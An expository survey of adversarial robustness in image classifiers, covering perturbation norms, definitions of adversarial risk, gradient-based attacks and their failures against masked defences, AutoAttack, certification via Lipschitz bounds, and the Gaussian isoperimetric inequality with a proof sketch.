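# Isoperimetric Guarantees and Attack-Based Tests of Adversarial Robustness

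## Adversarial examples and what can be measured about them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as a sequence of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. Most current classifiers are neural networks. They learn from labelled pictures how to turn these numbers into a score for each label, and they return the label with the highest score. They classify ordinary pictures very well, but a tiny change to the numbers, often too small to see, can make them return the wrong label. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it.

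A classifier is adversarially robust when no change within the limit can make it err. The usual test is an attack, which searches for a harmful change. A failed search may mean that no harmful change exists or that the search was poor, and poor searches have misled the field many times. The alternative is proof, and one source of proofs is isoperimetric inequalities. These geometric results put a lower bound on how much a set of a given size must grow when it is enlarged by a given distance. A proof of this kind covers every change of a given size, so its conclusion does not depend on an attacker's skill.

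### A panda that becomes a gibbon

The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection, on a photograph of a panda and an altered copy. To make the copy, they raised or lowered every number in the photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two images look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology review that reprints the picture.

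Those small moves increased the network's error because of their signs. For each number, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the error, and moved it that way. The effects of moves chosen like this add up, while those of random moves of the same size tend to cancel out. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε × m × n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if the weights have an average size of 0.01, moving each value by 0.007 shifts the score by about 10.5.

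Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave enough like weighted sums for this to be the main cause of adversarial examples. Researchers still dispute the cause. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial examples get easier to construct as image resolution rises, but did not determine whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

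### How large is a small change?

Any claim about robustness needs a measure of change and a limit on it. Write δ₁, …, δₙ for the changes to the n pixel values. Two measures, or norms, dominate the literature:

- the ℓ2 norm, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), is the Euclidean length of the change;
- the ℓ∞ norm, the largest |δᵢ|, is the biggest change to any one value.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed in the stated norm. The panda picture used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007. Croce and Hein (2020) used the budgets below to re-test dozens of published defences in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The fourth column gives ε√n, the length of the longest ℓ2 change that fits inside the ℓ∞ budget.

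| Dataset | Values per image | ℓ∞ budget | Longest ℓ2 change within it | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs, ten classes) | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet (photographs, at 224 × 224 pixels) | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 3 |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms allow quite different changes to an image. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by half its range if the others stay fixed, while the ℓ∞ budget allows a faint change to every value, with a combined ℓ2 length of more than three times 0.5. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same method at two ℓ∞ budgets, and could prove 65% of test images safe at 2/255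 but only 36% at 8/255.

These budgets are conventions, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. The budgets are meant to be small enough that a change within them never alters the true label, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* for their public leaderboard of robust models. Much of the theory depends on that assumption, which can fail.

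### Three definitions of adversarial risk

Write h(x) for the classifier's label on an input x, c(x) for the true label, and x′ for a changed version of x within the budget. When has the attacker succeeded? Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three answers:

- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the classifier's label has moved;
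- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so x′ lies in the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong;
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the changed input no longer gets the original's true label.

Under each definition, the adversarial risk is the probability that an input drawn from the data has at least one such x′ within distance ε. If small changes never alter the true label, c(x′) equals c(x), and the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions coincide. If the classifier is also right on every unchanged input, all three definitions coincide, including prediction change. Both conditions nearly hold for an accurate classifier and a small budget, so experimenters seldom need to specify which definition they use.

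The definitions can assign very different risks to a perfect classifier. Its error region is empty, so its error-region risk is zero at any budget. In one example, the inputs are random strings of bits instead of images, and the true label is 1 exactly when ten particular bits all equal 1. A formula that Diochnos and colleagues derived shows that a perfect classifier for this rule has a prediction-change risk of 638/1,024, or 62%, when the attacker may flip up to five bits. The corrupted-instance risk is the same. But none of those flips causes a mistake, because the true label changes whenever the prediction does.

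A classifier's prediction can also be hard to change even when a misclassified input is nearby. Suppose the true rule involves five bits and the classifier has learned an overcautious rule that requires a hundred. Changing its prediction takes 50 bit flips on average, which looks very robust, but by the bounds of Diochnos and colleagues, reaching an input it mislabels takes at most six. They recommend the error-region definition as the default because it counts only real mistakes.

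Something similar happens with real images when the budget is large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits, within the budget, to look like other digits, then asked a panel of people to label them. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, their automated method changed the human label for 21% of the images. At 0.4 it changed the label for 37%, and alterations made by hand changed it for 88%. One of the models they tested was proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test digits under any change up to 0.4. The proof was sound, and the model kept its label even when the digit had turned into a different one. On the handmade images, its label matched the human label only 12% of the time. This model is highly robust under the corrupted-instance definition but not under the error-region definition.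 MNIST is an extreme case, since 0.3 is nearly a third of the full range from black to white. Budgets of 4/255 or 8/255 on photographs leave much less room to change what an image shows.

The choice also determines which classifiers a theorem can cover. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that impossibility results based on the error region apply only to classifiers that already make some errors. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues uses prediction change instead, so it also covers perfect classifiers, but it assumes that no class has its images too densely concentrated in any part of the space.

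### What can be known about a given classifier

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget, which equals one minus the corrupted-instance risk. Researchers want to know this quantity, but in general they cannot compute it exactly. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that every known method requires computation that grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy from above and below.

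From above comes accuracy under attack, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after particular attacks. Every successful attack exhibits a real failure, but a failed one may have missed something, so this figure can only be too high. A stronger attack lowers it and tightens the bound, usually at a higher computing cost, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains. (Leaderboards often print this number under the heading "robust accuracy", which invites confusion.) From below comes certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which someone has proved that the label is correct and stays correct throughout the budget. Proof methods often fail on inputs that are in fact safe, so this figure can only be too low. For the same classifier, inputs, norm and budget:

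certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

In a hypothetical test on ten images, the classifier gets image 10 wrong without any attack, an attack succeeds on images 7, 8 and 9, and a proof method certifies images 1 to 4. Images 5 and 6 are undecided because both the attack and the proof failed on them. Accuracy under attack is 60%, certified accuracy is 40%, and the robust accuracy on these ten images is 40%, 50% or 60%. If a better attack then broke image 6 and a sharper proof certified image 5, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy would both be 50%, and the robust accuracy would be known exactly, although the classifier had not changed.

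In practice the undecided group can be very small or very large. Melis and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network against attacks, and used it as the teacher for a second network trained to be easy to verify. At a budget of 8/255, the teacher scored 42.0% under attack, but the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images they gave it within 1,000 seconds each, so they put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero. The student scored 36.7% under attack and 35.8% certified. These results don't show which network is more robust, because the student's robust accuracy on the test images is between 35.8% and 36.7%, while the teacher's could be anywhere up to 42.0%.

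A different kind of bound comes from the data alone. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines intrinsic robustness as the highest robust accuracy that any classifier in a stated family could reach on a data distribution. The paper's family contains every classifier with at least a given rate of ordinary error. An attack succeeds if it moves an input into the error region, the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong, so an input is at risk exactly when it lies within ε of that region. Suppose every set with at least 5% of the probability grows to at least 30% when all points within ε of it are added. Then every classifier with a 5% error rate has an adversarial risk of at least 30%. If small changes also preserve true labels, its robust accuracy is at most 70%, regardless of its design or how well it has survived attacks. The bound does not identify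 which inputs fail, and a classifier's robust accuracy can be far below it.

### Steepness, margins and safe distances

The simplest way to certify an image uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. A function F has Lipschitz constant at most L if

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

A classifier's label changes abruptly, so the constant has to describe the scores behind the label. With two labels, the margin F is the winner's score minus its rival's. If F has constant L and the margin at x is M, moving the image by a distance r can reduce the margin by at most L × r, so the label cannot change while r is below the safe distance M/L. With more than two labels, one can compute a margin and a constant for each rival and keep the smallest safe distance, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point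 Execution* (2026) describes.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that needs only one constant L for the whole list of scores, with ℓ2 distances throughout. The safe distance is then M/(√2 L). The √2 appears because the winner's score can fall while a rival's rises, so the gap between them can change by up to √2 times the distance the list of scores moves. With a margin M of 1.5 and L = 1, the safe distance is 1.06, which is more than the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. With L = 10 it is 0.106, so the certificate fails at that budget, although the image may still be safe.

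The weighted sum in the panda arithmetic fits the same formula. Its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, about 1,505. If the sign of the score decides between two labels, an image with a score of 5 is guaranteed to keep its label only if no pixel value changes by more than 0.0033, which is less than half the change that Goodfellow and colleagues made.

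L is hard to find for an ordinary trained network. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but it is usually much larger than L. Brau and colleagues conclude that useful certificates need networks built with a known constant and trained for large margins. They also stress that a safe distance shows only that the label is stable. The label may still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only images that the network labels correctly.

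### Three uses of isoperimetry

Isoperimetric inequalities are used here in different ways, and the results of one use are easily attributed to another. Applied to the error region, they give limits that hold for all classifiers on a given kind of data, like the 70% ceiling above. They also apply to randomized smoothing, in which a classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. There they give a safe distance around the image that grows with the size of the majority.

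The remaining use of isoperimetry relates a model's size to its steepness. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that the data satisfy an isoperimetric condition and derived a "law of robustness", by which a model that fits noisy data must have either a great many parameters or a large Lipschitz constant. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that the condition matters because it sharply limits how much a function of moderate steepness can vary over high-dimensional data.

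Only smoothing certificates establish that a particular classifier is robust at a given image. A classifier can satisfy a proven limit on robustness and still have no robust accuracy, and a model with more than enough parameters can still have outputs that change sharply when the input changes slightly.

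## How attacks measure robustness and when they overstate it

Accuracy under attack is only as reliable as the attacker's search for errors. Given an image and a budget ε, the attacker looks for an error in the ball of images within distance ε of it. The attacker can't check every image in the ball, because there are too many. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take up to 17 levels, which gives up to about 10^3,780 candidates.

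Most attacks use a loss to guide their search, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The network computes each label's probability by raising e to the power of that label's score and dividing by the sum of these powers over all labels.

### Climbing the loss

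Projected gradient descent, or PGD, climbs the loss in small steps. (The name comes from descending the negative of the loss.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

The gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, moving every value up or down by the step size α, whichever increases the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original or left the range from 0 to 1. The attack recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats. The panda attack is a single step with α = ε. Taking several smaller steps usually works better because the gradient changes as the image changes.

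PGD can get stuck at an image that has a higher loss than its neighbours but not the highest in the ball. Attackers therefore run it from several random starting points and count the attack as successful if any run causes an error. Using more steps and more starts can lower the measured accuracy. On one MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy after 40 steps from one start, and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starts. On a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, increasing the steps from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

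"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together. The paper conjectures that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledges that an isolated image with far higher loss could still exist nearby.

The same search gives a way to train networks. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss:

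min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. At each training step, it alters the images, and the network learns to label the altered versions correctly.

### An error behind a flat loss

PGD fails when the gradient carries no useful information, a problem known as gradient masking. A classifier whose input is a single pixel value x can illustrate this. Suppose the original input is x = 0.50, the correct label is A, the only other label is B, and the attack can change x by at most 0.03. Suppose also that A's score minus B's score is 100 × (0.52 − x). The classifier then outputs A below 0.52 and B above it, so every x between 0.52 and 0.53 is an adversarial example.

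At x = 0.50 the difference in scores is 2, so the probability of A is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. The gradient of the cross-entropy is 100 × 0.12 = 12. Because the gradient is positive, PGD raises x, which soon crosses 0.52.

Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves the label at every x unchanged, but it raises the difference at x = 0.50 to 200 and lowers the probability of B to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot hold a positive number that small, so the computer stores zero. The gradient becomes zero too, so PGD stays at 0.50 however many steps it takes and misses the errors that begin 0.02 away.

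Random starts would let the attack succeed here, because the model misclassifies a sixth of the allowed interval. They help much less when the input has thousands of pixel values, because random changes to the pixels tend to cancel out. A better fix is to divide the scores by 100 again, or to have the attack maximize the difference in scores instead of the cross-entropy.

Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 defence in which almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero until they divided the network's scores by a constant. The network's accuracy fell from 81.3% on unaltered images to 79.7% under an improved version of PGD that maximised the cross-entropy, and to 40.2% under a combination of attacks that included one whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores.

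### Nine defences from one conference

Gradient masking was common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed without proof to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on unusable gradients. They defeated six of those completely and one partly, at the budgets used in the original papers.

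One defence, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a string of bits, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Small changes to a pixel usually don't change the bits, so the gradient through the encoding is useless. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had scored 80% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone.

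Randomness can also make an attack miss errors. Another defence randomly resized and padded every image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was of little use against the next. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at every step of their attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

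In other defences, a long chain of computations made the gradient shrink to nothing or blow up. PixelDefend, for example, used a generative model to clean each image before classification. Its reported accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 fell to 9%. The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which was built on a similar idea. The attack worked on only 45% of MNIST images.

Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of masked gradients. One is that random guessing finds errors that gradient attacks miss. Another is that accuracy stays above zero under an attack with no limit on the change, even though the attacker could replace the whole image. The two papers without masked gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy reported in either.

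### Thirteen more, most of them already tested

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to test. Such attacks were rare in defence papers in 2017 and nearly universal by 2020, but the evaluations were still often wrong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen defences from leading conferences, choosing each to illustrate a different idea. They read the papers and the code, formed a hypothesis about what had gone wrong in each evaluation, and built an attack around it. They circumvented all thirteen, including one for speech recognition, though they did not reduce every one to zero. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

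| Defence | Problem with the original test | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy in original test | Accuracy in re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Outputs jump, so gradients mislead | 8/255 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 0.01 | 48% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Numerically unstable gradients | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | Gradients not averaged over randomness | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
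| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Gradients not averaged over randomness | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | Unsuitable objective | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Breaking the ensemble diversity defence took little ingenuity. The defence combines several networks trained to disagree about the wrong labels, and its original evaluation ran PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

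The published results for the error-correcting defence should have raised suspicion. They showed nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square. A classifier can give that square only one label, so it would be correct only for images from that class. The designers nevertheless read their chart as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

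The asymmetrical defence is a harder case, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. It trains one detector per class and picks the class whose detector responds most strongly. The designers tested it with an adaptive attack meant to maximise the strongest response among the wrong classes. But raising all the detectors' responses equally also increases that maximum and leaves the prediction unchanged, so even a perfect search for the maximum could miss an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its detector's response relative to the others.

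With Mixup inference, the network scored 43.9%, close to the 42.5% it scored without the defence, so the defence added almost nothing. None of these attacks needed new techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### A fixed set of attacks becomes the standard

Croce and Hein argued in the same year that the field needed an automatic test all the same. A 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues had already told researchers to use adaptive attacks, vary their methods and check that each search had converged. Some papers that tried to follow it still overstated their robustness. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with settings that the user does not have to tune:

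- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls, going back to the best image found so far.
- Auto-PGD on a ratio of score differences aims at nine wrong labels in turn. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so the trick in the one-pixel example has no effect.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack searches at random without using gradients, and tries up to 5,000 altered versions of each image.

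AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Using several attacks matters because masking can make one fail without affecting another. On one CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 89.5% accuracy, while Auto-PGD on the ratio loss left 0%. For 48 of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

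Attack results depend heavily on the attack's settings, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out, so a fixed procedure makes results from different papers easier to compare. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and range of attacks. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

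Croce and Hein meant AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but it can still overstate robustness. It left 18.5% accuracy on a network defended with k-winners-take-all, while an attack that Tramèr and colleagues tailored to the defence left 0.16%. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks to RobustBench, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that it has overestimated robustness.

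### Newer defences and newer audits

Designers can also get around a fixed test, deliberately or not. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied defences that give every real class a "dummy" partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has twenty outputs instead of ten. Training steers altered pictures of cats towards the "dummy cat" class, which the classifier's final step converts back to "cat".

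AutoAttack tries to push the score for "cat" below some other score. The easiest one to raise is usually the dummy cat's, so the attack often moves towards inputs that the classifier still gets right. Yu and colleagues wrote a loss that penalises both cat outputs, with more weight on whichever is currently higher. On one such defence, at a budget of 8/255, AutoAttack left 58.6% accuracy after 4,900 steps. The new attack left 32.0% after 100 steps, and a version that also targeted particular wrong classes left 29.5% after 1,000. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the same defence's accuracy fell from 25.2% under AutoAttack to 10.6%. AutoAttack ran for enough steps on both datasets but optimised the wrong objective.

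*Auto-ART* (2026), a review combined with a testing tool, reports similar problems with defences that use a diffusion model to clean an image before classifying it. It describes work by Kassis and colleagues showing that faulty gradients and tests with only one random cleaning had inflated the measured robustness of these defences. Researchers have seen the same pattern in defences for language models, where attacks tailored to a defence often succeed after standard attacks have failed.

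Another kind of test looks for a network's weakest points instead of measuring its average performance. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* describes an audit that plants "canaries", training images with deliberately wrong labels. The auditors chose images that a reference network could barely tell from another class and labeled them as that class. After training, they took the canaries whose false label the network had learned and searched for a small change to each image that would make the network predict the true label.

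When canaries made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and the network was trained with ordinary adversarial training, attacks with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on 91.1% of the learned canaries. A 20-step PGD attack succeeded on only 36.8% of ordinary, correctly classified images. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, attacks succeeded on 64.3% of the learned canaries. The audit therefore detected a large difference between two networks whose accuracy under attack on ordinary images differed by less than two points.

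The auditors picked canaries that were likely to be fragile and trained the network to mislabel them, so a successful "attack" here restores a correct label. The gap between 91.1% and 36.8% therefore does not mean that the usual test missed most of the errors on ordinary images. The audit also covered two defences that come with proofs, including randomized smoothing. The proven safe distances were much shorter for canaries than for ordinary images, but no attack succeeded within those distances.

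### The case for attacks, and its limit

Attacks remain indispensable because they work on any classifier, including those too large or irregular for current proof methods. Square Attack needs only the network's scores. A successful attack also produces an image that anyone can feed to the network to confirm the error.

Adversarial training has largely held up against stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues published their adversarially trained networks and invited others to break them. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed accuracy under attack in 2018. In 2020, AutoAttack lowered it from 47.0% to 44.0% for the CIFAR-10 network, while other defences lost 30 points or more. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks in Croce and Hein's comparison built on adversarial training, and Yu and colleagues still counted it among the most effective approaches in 2026. Some versions are less reliable,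 however. *Auto-ART* cites work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES, a form of adversarial training, masked its gradients under some training settings.

Years of failed attempts are good evidence that the network's robust accuracy is close to 44%, but they do not prove that it is even as high as 30%, because a better search might still lower the figure. Athalye and colleagues noted that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while a defender must show that none can. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps and added restarts in their attack on the asymmetrical defence, its accuracy fell by only one more point. They thought a much larger drop unlikely, but wrote that without a certificate their evaluation would "ultimately always be empirical".

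Researchers turned to proofs to establish a lower bound on accuracy under any attack. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the MNIST network that best withstood AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3 had been trained so that its robustness could be proved. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so a better attack on those test images within that budget could lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points.

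## The isoperimetric inequality and concentration of measure

The circle has the shortest boundary of all plane figures with a given area. The classical isoperimetric inequality is P² ≥ 4πA for a figure with area A and perimeter P, with equality only for the circle. It generalizes to n dimensions, where the ball has the smallest surface area for a given volume.

An equivalent version of the isoperimetric inequality avoids measuring boundaries. The ε-expansion of a set is the set together with every point within distance ε of it. Ledoux (1994), in *Isoperimetry and Gaussian Analysis*, states that among all sets of a given volume, the ball has the smallest ε-expansion, for every ε. For example, a disc of area 1 expanded by 0.1 has area 1.386, while a square of area 1 grows to 1.431. The two versions agree because a very small expansion adds a volume of about ε times the boundary. The expansion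 version also applies to irregular sets whose boundary is hard to measure, which is useful because nobody knows how irregular a neural network's error region is.

Adversarial risk depends on the probability, not the volume, of the error region's ε-expansion. The isoperimetric question is then which set of probability α gains the least probability when expanded by ε. The answer depends on the distribution, and mathematicians know it exactly for only a few distributions.

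### The Gaussian inequality

The most important of these is the standard Gaussian distribution, which draws n numbers independently, each from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Write Φ(t) for the probability that one such number is at most t:

Φ(t) = (1/√(2π)) × ∫ e^(−x²/2) dx, taken from −∞ to t

So Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(−2.33) = 0.01. The inverse function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a position on the line, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33.

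Sudakov and Tsirel'son (1974), in *Extremal properties of semi-spaces for spherically symmetrical measures*, and Borell (1975), in *The Brunn-Minkowski Inequality in Gauss Space*, independently proved the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set A has probability α, its ε-expansion A_ε (with ε measured in the ℓ2 norm) satisfies

P(A_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

Equality holds when A is a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary. Rotating the Gaussian distribution doesn't change it, so we can assume the half-space consists of the points whose first coordinate is at most some number a. Its probability is then Φ(a). Expanding it by ε moves the boundary from a to a + ε, so its probability becomes Φ(a + ε).

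For α = 0.01, the half-space's boundary starts 2.33 standard deviations from the mean. The table compares the half-space's growth with that of two other sets of the same probability.

| Set with probability 1% | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 9% | 37% | 95% |
| Two opposite half-spaces, 0.5% each | 12% | 56% | 100% |
| Ball around the mean, n = 784 | 19% | 70% | over 99.9% |

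Under a standard Gaussian distribution, expanding a ball adds more probability than expanding a half-space of equal probability, even though the ball is the shape that grows least in volume. In 784 dimensions, the distance of a random draw from the mean has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so adding 1 to the ball's radius covers about 1.4 standard deviations of that distance. Moving the half-space's boundary by 1 covers one standard deviation of the first coordinate.

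Half-spaces are not the slowest-growing sets for every distribution. Bobkov and Houdré (1999), in *Characterization of Gaussian Measures by the Isoperimetric Property of Half-Spaces*, studied distributions with two or more coordinates drawn independently from the same one-dimensional distribution. They proved that if half-spaces with a boundary perpendicular to a coordinate axis always grow least in ℓ2 distance, the one-dimensional distribution must be Gaussian.

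### A proof by way of the sphere

According to Ledoux, Sudakov and Tsirel'son used the same proof as Borell. It starts from the surface of a sphere, where Paul Lévy and Erhard Schmidt had already solved the isoperimetric problem. The slowest-growing sets there are caps, the pieces a flat cut slices off.

A limit connects the sphere to the Gaussian. Pick a random point on a sphere of radius √N in N + 1 dimensions, keep its first n coordinates and discard the rest. As N grows, the distribution of the n remaining coordinates approaches the standard Gaussian. To see why, produce the random point by drawing N + 1 independent standard Gaussian numbers and rescaling the whole list to length √N. For large N the list already has a length close to √N, so the rescaling hardly changes the numbers. (This fact usually goes by the name of Poincaré's lemma. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities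 in high-dimensional convex sets*, relates that Diaconis and Freedman searched Poincaré's writings for it in vain, and found it in a 1914 book by Borel.)

The proof then takes five steps:

1. Let A be a set in n dimensions with Gaussian probability α, and choose a number b slightly below Φ⁻¹(α). Lift A to the sphere by taking every point whose first n coordinates lie in A.
2. Compare the lifted set with the cap of points whose first coordinate is at most b. For large N, the lifted set has a probability near α and the cap has one near Φ(b), which is smaller.
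3. By the inequality on the sphere, the ε-expansion of the lifted set is at least as probable as the ε-expansion of the cap.
4. Discarding coordinates never increases a distance. Every point in the expansion of the lifted set therefore projects to a point in A_ε, so A_ε is at least as probable as the expanded cap in the limit.
5. A very large sphere is almost flat, so expanding the cap by ε moves its edge from b to nearly b + ε. Letting N grow gives P(A_ε) ≥ Φ(b + ε), and letting b rise to Φ⁻¹(α) completes the proof.

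Latała's *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures* describes two later proofs that do not need the sphere. Ehrhard gradually reshaped a set into a half-space, and Bobkov started from an elementary inequality for a distribution on two points.

### Short distances in a large space

The Gaussian inequality does not depend on the dimension n, so a set with probability 1% grows to at least 95% at ε = 4 whether n is 1 or 150,528. As n grows, however, a distance of 4 becomes smaller relative to the distances between typical points. The squared length of a standard Gaussian vector is a sum of n squares that average 1 each, so its typical length is √n. Two independent draws are typically √(2n) apart.

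| Values per image | Typical length | Typical distance between two draws | 4 as a share of typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 28 | 40 | 14% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 55 | 78 | 7% |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 388 | 549 | 1% |

In one dimension, a distance of 4 covers most of the bell curve. In 150,528 dimensions, 4 is only about 1% of a typical vector's length, yet any set that holds 1% of the probability is still within that distance of nearly every point. This is possible for a half-space because a typical vector's length comes from its many coordinates, each with a size of about 1, while entering the half-space requires a change in only one direction. The isoperimetric inequality guarantees that every other set of the same probability is at least as easy to reach.

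Two particular draws are still hundreds of units apart, and the inequality gives no guarantee about reaching a single point, which has probability zero. But even a set with a probability of one in a million grows to at least half of the space at ε = 4.75. A half-space would need a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴ for this growth to require ε = 14, which is half the typical length when n = 784.

All these distances are in units of the standard deviation. If each coordinate has standard deviation σ, the bound becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ). With σ = 0.1, the bound for a set with probability 1% reaches 95% at ε = 0.4, and the typical length for n = 3,072 falls from 55 to 5.5. The ratio of ε to the typical length stays the same.

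Unequal spreads alter that ratio. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extended the inequality to Gaussians with correlated coordinates and to other norms, including ℓ∞. In the ℓ2 norm, σ becomes the largest standard deviation in any direction, and the slowest-growing set is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to that direction.

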